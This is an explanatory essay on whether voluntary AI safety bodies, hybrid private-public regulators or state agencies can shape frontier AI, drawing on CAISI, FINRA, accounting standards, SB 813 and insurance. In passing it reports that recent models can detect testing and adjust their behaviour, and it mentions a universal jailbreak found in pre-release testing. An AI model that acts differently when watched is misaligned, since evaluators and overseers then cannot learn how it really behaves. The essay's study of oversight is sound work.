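# Can an AI safety body without enforcement power shape frontier AI? Independent institutions and state-backed regulation compared

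## Kinds of AI safety body and the powers they can have

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Over the past few years, a number of organisations have formed to test these companies' models, advise the companies or write rules for them. Most of these organisations cannot make a company do anything. A coercion-free body can test, advise, publish and certify, but cannot compel, fine or block anyone. Can such a body change what the companies build and release, or does it need legal backing, or does the state have to do the job itself?

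"Most capable at a given time" is a loose definition. It is good enough for a research institute choosing what to study, but a regulator that means to impose fines needs a clear threshold. Australia has yet to set one. Its government, which announced plans for mandatory rules in November 2026, refers to "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a threshold based on computing power, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

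### Who controls a body, and what it can compel

Arguments about AI safety bodies tend to confuse who funds and runs a body with what it can make a company do. The confusion usually comes from the word "independent", which can mean free of the companies, free of the government, or too powerful for anyone to ignore. These properties vary separately, and at least one real body exists for each combination of private or governmental control with weak or strong powers.

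| | Cannot compel a company | Can compel a company |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | METR, a US nonprofit that tests models by agreement with their developers | FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers with powers granted by federal law |
| **Governmental** | The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test the models that developers agree to hand over | The European Commission under the AI Act, which can demand information, fine companies and act against a model |

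METR is an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests the models or safety practices of a company it is not part of. OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models before release, and the AI companies it works with supply it with computing credits (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). METR is therefore independent of government but still depends on the companies. The state funds the UK institute and CAISI, so they don't depend on companies for funding, but they still depend on them for access because neither has a legal right to see a model.

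The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation funded by its member firms. US law generally requires firms that deal in securities with the public to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act don't depend on membership. It can require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

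The table can also be used to classify proposed bodies, which do not always belong in the same cell as the bodies they are modelled on. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to model the authority on FINRA. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a body "without government oversight", which would put it in the same cell as METR.

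Each kind of ownership has its own weaknesses, which have little to do with how much power a body has. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, the economist Wallsten (2026) argues that bodies inside government are politically fragile, that universities can close their centres, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and that bodies funded by industry drift towards whatever the industry can agree on. He proposes a freestanding research institution of about fourteen scholars, costing some $12 million a year, with an endowment that the donor cannot take back. It would study actors, incentives and institutions, and would not need access to the companies' models. The endowment is a sensible answer to the problem of who controls the institution, but it would not give the institution power over companies, which could ignore any findings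 they disliked.

### How the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI

Wallsten's example of political fragility is the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and in August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that "safety" was gone from the name and quoted Lutnick's pledge that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had worked through voluntary agreements and guidelines and had no power to limit anyone.

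Work with developers remained voluntary after the change. The centre took its new name in autumn 2026, and its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. It helps write voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluates models for risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so it both tests the companies and argues for their interests overseas.

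CAISI has had considerable access to frontier models even though it has no right to demand it. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements, having renegotiated the two older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them.

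CAISI lacks stability. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. NIST's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, so the centre probably stopped that summer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn the administration asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer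 to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

Some of the testing work has gone to the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up a classified assessment of what AI models can do in cyber operations. Developers who take part may have to let the government see a "covered frontier model", a term with no public definition, for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since their contracts keep them from depending on developers' money. In August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for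 testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the text had not been released. Evidently, testing can be under state control without being open or giving the state power over developers, who can decline all of this.

### From publishing a paper to blocking a release

A standard is a written statement of what a company must do, or what a model must achieve, that is precise enough for somebody else to check. For example, a standard might require a company to test for specific capabilities by a specific method and to hold the release if the score passes a set threshold. "Test your models carefully" is too vague to be a standard. In an audit, someone outside the team responsible compares what the company did with what the standard requires. Without a standard, an auditor can only offer an opinion. An audit differs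 from an evaluation, which measures what a model can do and may not involve a standard.

Here is what a body can do to a company, from the weakest power to the strongest.

1. Publish research. Anyone can do this with public information, and the company risks only its reputation.
2. Test with permission. The company opens the door, and it can set the terms or close the door again.
3. Certify. The body declares that a company or model meets a standard, and its sanction is to refuse. A refusal hurts if customers, insurers or investors ask to see the certificate.
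4. Expel a member. The company joined and accepted the rules, and the body throws it out for breaking them. This hurts to the extent that membership was worth having.
5. Fine. The company pays for a breach whether or not it agrees that there was one.
6. Block a release. The company may not put the model on the market, or has to take it off.

A safety body can hold the first four powers without legal authority, but it needs that authority for anything beyond them. A private club can write fines into its membership contract, and courts may enforce them, but a company that finds the fines too high can resign. Only law can bind a company that wants to leave or a developer that never joined. Testing without the developer's permission also requires a statute, though it seems like a modest extension of the second power. Law can also make the weaker powers much stronger. Expulsion from FINRA is serious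 because a broker generally needs to be a member to do business with the public, whereas expulsion from a voluntary AI club might bring only brief bad publicity.

The sixth power can be full or partial. The US Food and Drug Administration has the full power over medical devices, many of which need its authorisation before sale. The AI Act does not require such authorisation for general-purpose models. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses, so its power applies mostly after release.

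The order reflects formal strength, not necessarily effect. A damning report published in the week of a company's stock market listing might influence it more than a small fine. Much of the dispute is about how much this kind of pressure can achieve.

A company can be subject to these powers through a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds to set and police rules for its own members. Such an organisation may have powers granted by law, as FINRA does. A regulatory backstop is a law or regulator that acts, or credibly threatens to act, when voluntary rules fail. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary commitment on internal controls and outside auditors. There is no sign so far that the accord has a backstop. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

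*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which has three conditions. Someone must be able to observe the company's conduct, a competent body must be able to make the company justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. A body without coercive power can often meet the first condition while the company cooperates. It can ask for a justification but not compel one, and the only formal consequences it can impose are refusing a certificate or ending a membership. Rost rates the Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices "strong" on accountability because all three conditions are met there, with consequences that include recalls and withdrawn authorisations. He stresses that these ratings are his own judgment. Most of the devices are also narrow systems that reviewers can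 still assess.

His paper also has a warning for advocates of state power. Recent frontier models can detect that someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model may not show how it will act in use. If this is right, a regulator with a legal right of inspection would learn less about an AI model than about a pacemaker, and could hold all the powers on the list and still not know when to use them.

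### What would count as shaping frontier AI

Showing that a safety body has shaped frontier AI requires identifying something a company did differently because of it. The number of evaluations a body has done, such as CAISI's 40 or so, measures only its activity, as do counts of reports, meetings and signatures.

The clearest case of a safety body's influence is a company delaying the release of a finished model because of what the body found. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in spring 2026 over cybersecurity risks, but Hatheway treats this as a decision left to executives' discretion. It counts as influence by an outside body only if that body's findings were decisive.

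Safeguards added before or after release, such as filters, security fixes or restrictions on who may use a feature, are more common and harder to see. NIST's May 2026 announcement lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the testing agreements are meant to drive, but it gives no examples, possibly because the fixes are confidential. Confidentiality is a standing problem with this kind of evidence, since testers often agree not to disclose the flaws they find.

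A body may also start a practice that companies copy from their rivals. Pre-release testing by the US government covered two companies in August 2024 and five by May 2026, so the practice spread, but these figures don't show whether it made any model safer. Copying matters especially for a body without enforcement power, because it is the main way such a body can influence companies it has no dealings with.

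A voluntary rule can also slowly become law. Australia's proposal would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and to publish safety and security frameworks, both of which began as voluntary practices. A frontier safety framework is usually a company's own published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of model capability. If Australia legislates, the people who developed these practices can fairly claim some influence, even if no company ever changed course at their request. However, influence gained this way would weaken the argument that the law was never needed.

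In all four cases, it is hard to know what the company would have done anyway. Companies have their own reasons to avoid disasters, and they like to credit outside advice for decisions they had already made. Evidence of outside influence is strongest where the company first resisted the change or where the change cost it money.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and would have each company answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Those who do want a common body hold three competing positions. The first is that an institution outside government can make frontier AI safer through research, testing and advice, and will do it better if it compels nobody, does not lobby and does not ask for limits on computing power. The second is that a private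 body should write and enforce the rules, but that companies will follow them only if regulators can act against those that cheat or leave. The third is that the state must hold the power itself, because decisions with this much at stake for the public should not depend on the consent of the companies that profit from them.

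## The case for a body that neither compels nor lobbies

The strict version of the case for a body without coercive power also requires that the body not lobby or ask for limits on computing power. Whether such limits would work is largely a technical question, but the reasons for giving the body no power and keeping it out of legislation are mostly political.

Nobody prominent seems to make the full case for a body that neither compels nor lobbies. A Berkeley law professor, an economist at a Washington think tank, the head of a group that promotes private testing, and two writers with a plan for philanthropists each make part of it, but most of them also want a role for the law. The few writers who reject coercion on principle come closest to making the full case, but they say the least about institutions.

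### Access that a company can take back

Testing whether an unreleased model can break into a bank's network requires running it, ideally with its safeguards off, and only the developer can provide it. METR and CAISI both get models this way. If METR tested a company's model while urging senators to fine that company, the company's lawyers would start to wonder why they were supplying evidence to an opponent. The company could then reduce METR's access without an open dispute, by handing over the next model four days before release instead of four weeks, or by leaving out the version without safeguards.

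This inference from incentives is easy to overstate. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts that OpenAI gave its GPT-5.5 model to the UK AI Security Institute before launch. The institute found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, and published the result. A company that tolerates that may also tolerate a policy paper. But the institute is part of a government that OpenAI wants to stay on good terms with, an advantage a nonprofit lacks.

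A tester could also protect its access through a contract instead of by staying out of politics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that companies commit money and access for several years in a single agreement, covering both internal and released systems, so that they can't quietly withdraw the money or the access. A tester with such a contract could comment freely on legislation, at least until the contract was up for renewal.

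If a tester keeps quiet about bills because it fears losing access, as the access argument assumes, it may soften its test results for the same reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about the safety of AI systems still rest on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies picked. An assessor who hopes to be picked again has reason to be tactful about its findings as well as about legislation, and a promise not to lobby doesn't change that.

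Wallsten avoids this problem because his approach doesn't need access. Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence without enriched uranium, and Wallsten thinks scholars of AI governance can likewise work from what is publicly known about the technology and the incentives of those who build it. But his institution has no access to lose, so the access argument gives it no reason to avoid lobbying. Its reason has to be credibility, since it wants lawmakers who disagree with each other to trust the same analysis.

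### Governments change, and can abuse their power

A government body changes when the government does, as the US AI Safety Institute did. Wallsten thinks its British counterpart "suffered a similar fate" when ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. That seems too harsh, because the British institute kept working well after the change of emphasis, testing GPT-5.5 before release and publishing its findings.

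In the United States, it has become legally harder to create a government body that is independent of the president. A 1935 Supreme Court precedent let Congress create commissions whose members the president could not fire at will. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and she sued. In June 2026 the court overruled the precedent and sided with Trump. As Lawfare, a site on law and national security, observes, the ruling removes one of the most popular designs for an AI regulator, an agency run by commissioners with protected terms.

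Gadinis builds his argument on that ruling. He reviews the proposals then circulating in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release, and the Treasury wanted a version of FINRA that reported to a Treasury official. He says the person in charge under each proposal would work for the president and could be fired at any time. He thinks only the Federal Reserve is free of this problem.

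A more serious worry than instability is that whoever can hold up a model's release can also bargain over what it tells its users. The TechRadar opinion column *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* describes a hypothetical in which officials search models for ideas about diversity and inclusion and demand that developers remove them before release. This is hard to rule out because the White House has withheld the text of its testing framework from the public.

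The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is just as alarmed. It describes the administration's arrangements as a "de facto AI model licensing system" and cites Trump's record of retaliating against his enemies, yet it concludes that Congress should legislate. Fear of abuse can therefore support either keeping the power away from the state or passing a statute that specifies what officials may test for, makes them publish their reasons and lets developers sue. The Slaughter ruling concerned who can fire an official, and it did not stop Congress from telling that official what to do. A private safety body also would not prevent a president from pressuring the companies directly.

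In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes a compromise. He runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, and he thinks the independence of federal commissions was always partly an illusion, since a commissioner who defied a president suffered for it one way or another. He wants to "insulate the facts" by separating the technical job of measuring what a model can do from the political job of deciding how to respond. Competing, accredited private testers would do most of the measuring, using risk thresholds set by Congress or through official rule-making, and CAISI would collect their results. Elected governments would keep the coercive decisions.

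If a dozen testers with different funders agree that a model can help build a weapon, an administration will find their conclusion harder to suppress than a report from one office. The weak point is accreditation. Freedman says a tester that loses its independence should lose its accreditation, but someone has to judge when that has happened. If that person answers to the Commerce Secretary, as CAISI's leaders do, an administration has an obvious way to get rid of a tester whose findings it dislikes.

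### Gadinis's model: the accounting standards board

Gadinis thinks companies already do much of what a regulator would ask. His best example is Microsoft, where an internal office has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But he thinks companies can't supply their own outsider to check that they followed their procedures. He cites OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to check the chief executive but collapsed when it came into conflict with him. California has started to register outside inspectors, but they lack a common written standard to inspect against. Gadinis wants an independent board to write one and a corps of auditors to apply it.

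His model is accounting, where the profession's own organisations set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. For about 25 years it was a club. Then the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 reformers separated the standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

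This is a good argument for letting an independent body write the rules, but a poor one for doing without compulsion. The board compels nobody, but the 140 jurisdictions do, and by Gadinis's account the club reformed only after a regulator with legal powers turned it down. The two fields also differ in practice, because an auditor can count the cash and check the invoices, while testers of frontier models still disagree about which tests are meaningful.

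### Speed, and working across borders

Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, start from what they call the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than governments can write rules for it. Congress is slow by design. A president can act quickly by executive order, but the next president can revoke it, as happened to the Biden administration's order of October 2023. A private board can revise its standard at its next meeting. If testers discover in March that models have learned to recognise a particular test, the board could require a different one by summer, possibly before a legislature has held a hearing.

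Revising a text is quick, but getting anyone to follow it can take decades. The accountants Gadinis describes needed 28 years just to get from a club to an independent board. A board that can tighten a rule in a month can also loosen it in a month, perhaps because a member company has a launch coming up. Legislatures are slow to repeal rules as well as to pass them, which is sometimes an advantage for a safety rule.

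The argument about borders is stronger, at least for now. A company that dislikes one country's law can move, or threaten to, so Harris and Deb think governments have to act together, which they find difficult. Wallsten recounts that the United States and Britain both refused to sign the joint declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the British because it did too little on governance and security and the Americans because it went too far towards regulation. Technical staff who don't work for a government aren't bound by its position, so they could write a test that developers in Paris and Hangzhou both use without either state having to concede anything.

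A neutral forum could also maintain a shared format for safety disclosures and a public register of evaluations, and lend expertise to countries that can't afford their own testers. It would neither regulate nor lobby. A fair early test would be whether two or three leading developers adopted the disclosure format.

Harris and Deb want philanthropists to fund an interim institution now, without waiting for governments to commit, and perhaps to hand it over to the United Nations later. Their precedent is Ted Turner's billion-dollar gift to the UN in 1997, made when the US government was withholding its dues. Foundations seem able to fund it. Harris and Deb estimate that US private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy.

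Philanthropic funding creates its own neutrality problem. Harris and Deb admit that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical and ask for checks on the funders. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. They mention that the Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019, second only to the US government's $893 million. The United Nations at least had member states to argue with its donors. Officials in Beijing might see little difference between an American agency and an American nonprofit funded by Silicon Valley fortunes. Harris and Deb also want binding regulation. They propose their institution as a stopgap that would help governments write compatible laws, so they agree with the strict view only about where to start.

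### Three meanings of "not lobbying"

Most people who say a safety body shouldn't lobby don't define lobbying. Suppose Congress is considering a bill that requires developers to run a particular test of a model's hacking ability before releasing it, and the body knows the test is out of date.

If "not lobbying" means not asking for laws, the body can tell the committee that the test is out of date and suggest a better one, because it never campaigned for the bill and takes no view on whether it should pass.

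If not lobbying means not commenting on bills, Congress may write an obsolete test into law without hearing from the body. This rule is the safest way to keep everyone's goodwill, but it wastes the body's knowledge when that knowledge would be most useful.

If not lobbying means giving evidence without recommendations, the body publishes results showing that several models passed the test but still broke into a simulated network. It can present those results to the committee and answer questions about them, but it won't say whether to amend the bill or drop it.

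Providing evidence without recommendations fits best with Freedman's division between measuring and deciding. It also partly suits Wallsten's institution. He describes its output as "analysis, not authority", and its products would include a yearly assessment of whether companies' safety frameworks constrain them, scenario studies for legislators and agreed accounts of what happened after an incident. But he also wants it to work out whether and how governments should act, and he would consider it a failure if it had not informed any government or company decision after five years. It is hard to do that work without ever recommending anything, because scholars who conclude that a rule would backfire have more or less told legislators to vote against it.

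### What US tax law allows

US tax law is much more permissive than any of these rules. A section 501(c)(3) charity may lobby if lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities. Because that test is vague, most public charities can choose a fixed spending limit instead. The limit starts at 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable work, rises more slowly after that and stops at $1 million a year. Wallsten's institution, with its $12 million budget, could spend about $750,000 a year on lobbying.

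For charities that choose the fixed limit, direct lobbying means telling legislators, their staff or officials who help shape legislation what the charity thinks of a specific bill or legislative proposal. Grassroots lobbying means giving the public such a view and urging people to act on it, for instance by calling their senators. The limit for grassroots lobbying is a quarter of the overall limit. "Legislation" covers the work of Congress, state legislatures and local councils, along with ballot measures. It doesn't cover agency rules or executive orders, so a charity can press the White House to change its framework for testing AI models without the spending counting towards either limit.

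The law also exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", even when the charity takes a position on a bill. The work must set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The charity can't circulate it only to people on one side or directly urge readers to act on the legislation. A separate exemption covers technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing, including recommendations if the committee asked for them.

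A testing organisation could therefore publish a careful study concluding that Congress should make testing before release compulsory, and send it to every member, without the tax authorities counting this as lobbying. Private foundations that fund such organisations have some reason to be more cautious, because they pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying, but they too may fund nonpartisan analysis. A safety body that refuses to make any recommendations is making a strategic choice, and it should defend that choice on strategic grounds.

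### If the body stays silent, the companies' lobbyists will not

AI companies lobby whether or not a safety body does. Harris and Deb recount two examples from the drafting of the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to pull its products out of Europe over a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, then backed down. Mistral, a French developer with a former French digital minister among its founders, fought the act's rules on general-purpose models. Wallsten cites a model by the political economist Steven Callander in which policymakers race to learn enough to regulate a new industry before it becomes powerful enough to shape the rules itself. If Callander is right, an expert body that stays silent for five years helps the companies win that race.

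Silence can also look partisan when a body is close to the industry. If the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning never comments on legislation while its members lobby, few people will regard it as neutral.

A safety body that doesn't lobby can leave that work to others, as long as it publishes its findings. The Center for American Progress already urges Congress to act, and findings are more useful to advocates on any side when the tester has no stake in the outcome. But if the tester has promised to keep a finding confidential, nobody else can bring it up at a hearing. The right to publish therefore matters more to a safety body than the right to lobby, and a body that gives up lobbying to keep its access should at least insist on publishing what it finds.

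### Renouncing law may mean renouncing the threat of it

Companies may cooperate with a private safety body partly because they expect something worse if they don't. A body that promises never to support legislation removes one source of that pressure.

Defenders of such a body can answer that another institution can make the threat. The accounting board never threatened anyone because the SEC could do so. A safety body can test and advise, and leave legislators to draw their own conclusions about companies that ignore it. This answer is sensible, but it implies that a body without coercive power works best when another institution has that power. Freedman, Harris and Deb would happily accept that, and Gadinis's own example depends on it.

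People who object to coercion on principle can't accept state enforcement. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* criticises a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, and argues that the paper's proposals to track chips and build in kill switches may do more harm than the dangers they address. The essay favours voluntary arrangements instead: competing private certifiers, bounties for open research on AI safety, cryptographic proofs that let a developer show compliance without revealing its model, liability insurance, and prediction markets for early warning. It concedes that central control would probably work better in a short emergency, but claims that decentralised methods do better over the long run because they adapt. That is a large concession, because an early catastrophe could leave no time to adapt.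 The essay also doesn't explain what would enforce a voluntary norm once breaking it became profitable.

### Strict libertarians may still compel those who endanger others

Libertarians generally accept force in self-defence, and most would let someone stop a neighbour from stacking dynamite against their wall, even if the neighbour didn't mean to hurt anyone. An AI developer that runs a real risk of killing people who never agreed to it is in a similar position. It collects the profits if things go well, while everyone else bears most of the loss if they don't. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company can't pay out more than it has, however much damage it does.

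Compulsory insurance is the remedy for ordinary risks, but a policy that pays out after everyone is dead is useless. Under "apocalypse insurance", the developer would instead have to pay people in advance for endangering them. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, and each life were valued at a modest $1 million, the company would owe $8 trillion before switching it on. On this view, a company that can't pay is taking something that belongs to other people, and stopping it is no more an infringement of liberty than stopping a thief.

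Libertarians have three replies. Murray Rothbard, one of the movement's leading theorists, allowed force only against direct and immediate threats, and feared that allowing it against vaguer ones would excuse any tyranny. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to set a premium, so an official would have to pick a number, and could set it high enough to bankrupt a company the president dislikes. Some people would also refuse the risk at any price, which would turn the payment scheme into a ban.

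These difficulties with setting a price are serious, but they don't show that a developer is entitled to impose the risk. Rothbard's rule also seems badly suited to a danger that might become immediate only when it was too late to act. A libertarian could prefer private enforcement, with insurers and trading partners refusing to deal with reckless developers, and still turn to governments because no private arrangement on that scale exists. Someone who accepts this can still defend a body without coercive power, but only on practical claims about access, speed and the abuse of power, any of which better evidence could overturn.

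## The case for a private body with the state behind it

A private AI safety body can pay salaries that the civil service can't, and it can revise its tests between model releases. A government can compel unwilling companies to take part. Supporters of a hybrid want to combine these advantages by having private experts write and apply the rules and the state impose consequences on companies that ignore them.

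Four designs follow this idea, and they differ mostly in how the state gets companies to take part. The state could control entry to the US market, as Demis Hassabis proposes, or offer protection from lawsuits, as the policy analyst Dean Ball does. A California bill, SB 813, began as a version of Ball's proposal. The state could also require developers to carry insurance and leave safety oversight to the insurers.

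### Hassabis's plan: voluntary tests first, compulsory ones later

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA and overseen by the federal government. The industry would provide most of the money, because good testers and the computing power for large-scale tests are expensive. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he describes a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and with seats for industry, government and open-source developers.

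The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set a threshold. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class" wherever it came from, and weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. Developers would hand over a Frontier-class model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, tried to get around its safeguards, or showed signs of deception. The body would revise the tests perhaps every three months. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

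At first, developers would submit models for testing voluntarily. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

That order is sensible because early tests will contain mistakes, which do less harm when nobody's product depends on the result. But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. The companies paying for the body could keep saying for years that the tests were not quite ready. A law could deal with this by setting a date on which the requirement starts unless the government publicly explains why the tests aren't fit for use.

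Hassabis's plan would give companies more predictability. In June, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls days after launch, and Anthropic had to disable both. It then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure, according to Axios. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Under the plan, a company would know beforehand what the government intended to test and would have a regular way to fix flaws found after release.

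However, as TechCentral points out, the plan would leave the government's export-control powers in place. A company could pass every test and still lose its model to a sudden directive. The arrangement gives the companies what they want only if the state binds itself as well as them, and an administration's promise to do so lasts until the next administration at most.

Hassabis also thinks companies will want to take part for the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab", because being tested would show that they matter. This seems to me the weakest part of the plan, because a company earns the title by building a sufficiently capable model, not by making it safe. If companies value the title, it gives them a reason to reach the frontier sooner. A public list of the models that had passed would be a better way to use companies' desire for prestige.

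He mentions almost in passing that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier companies if the danger became serious enough. This power would be much larger than the others, but he doesn't describe how the body would decide on a slowdown or what would happen to a company that kept going.

### Ball's plan: protection from lawsuits for companies that join

Dean Ball published his proposal in 2025, the year he also worked on AI policy in the White House. It gives the state a smaller role than Hassabis's proposal does. A legislature would authorise an agency to license private overseers that could show they were technically competent and independent of the industry. Each overseer would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose an overseer, submit to regular audits and receive a certificate, or stay out.

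A certified developer would be protected from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits over injuries and losses, when somebody else misused its model to cause harm. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the overseer withdrew the certificate because the developer broke the standards. The agency would review the overseers and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations.

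Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and patients die. Their families sue the developer. If the developer has no certificate, a jury might decide years later, with hindsight, whether it had taken reasonable care. If it has one, the families would have to show something close to recklessness. If they couldn't, they could pursue only the criminal, who probably has no money. Ball prefers standards that specialists write in advance to ones that courts piece together after each disaster. I find that fairly persuasive as a way to set standards, but it gives the developer certainty by leaving more of the loss with the injured. A compensation fund paid for by certified developers would answer part of this objection.

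The protection's value also depends on the lawsuits it prevents. A company that doubts any court would hold it responsible for someone else's crime has little reason to invite auditors in. The bargain therefore works better where liability law is strict, and a state that wanted companies to join might have to make it stricter first.

Competition among overseers could improve oversight or weaken it. A developer could leave an incompetent overseer for a better one, and different overseers could try different tests. But the developer is the customer, and it may prefer the least demanding overseer. The agency's power to revoke licences is supposed to prevent this, though the agency would need people who can tell a thorough audit of a frontier model from a superficial one to use that power well. The hybrid therefore reduces the state's need for expertise without removing it, and a shortage of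 such experts in government was a large part of the reason for using private overseers.

### California's SB 813

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 with the support of Fathom, which Freedman runs. The original bill had much the same structure as Ball's plan. California's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" for renewable three-year terms. An applicant had to submit a plan for dealing with serious risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act outside human control. Once designated, it could certify models, withdraw certificates from those that stopped meeting its requirements, and report every year to the attorney general and the legislature. The attorney general could revoke the designation of an organisation that did its job badly.

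Under the bill, developers would choose whether to seek certification, and those certified would gain a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. A developer that failed certification could still release its model but would have to go to court without that defence. Unlike the second stage of Hassabis's plan, the bill therefore created no power to block a release.

The strength of such a defence is among its most important details. If a certificate ends the case, an injured person gets nothing, even if the developer was careless about something the certifier never checked. If it creates only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, the injured person can try to rebut it with evidence, such as an email showing that engineers knew about the flaw. A presumption protects companies less, so fewer may join, but courts can still act as a check on lazy certifiers.

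Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version of the bill in September 2026. Gadinis finds only registration in California at present. Registration alone would be a much weaker check than designation under the original bill, which required an organisation to have an approved plan. It would also give developers little reason to hire an inspector unless a court, a customer or another law gave the result some weight.

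### Insurers as overseers

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Compulsory insurance would apply the same idea to AI. The state would require every frontier developer to carry cover for harm to other people. The insurer would decide what safeguards to demand, send in its own inspectors and set the premium according to what they found. A developer that nobody would insure couldn't legally release its model.

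Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium for full cover is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. If a safeguard costing $20 million a year halves that chance, the premium falls to $50 million. The developer then saves a net $30 million a year by adopting the safeguard, even if no official orders it or understands it.

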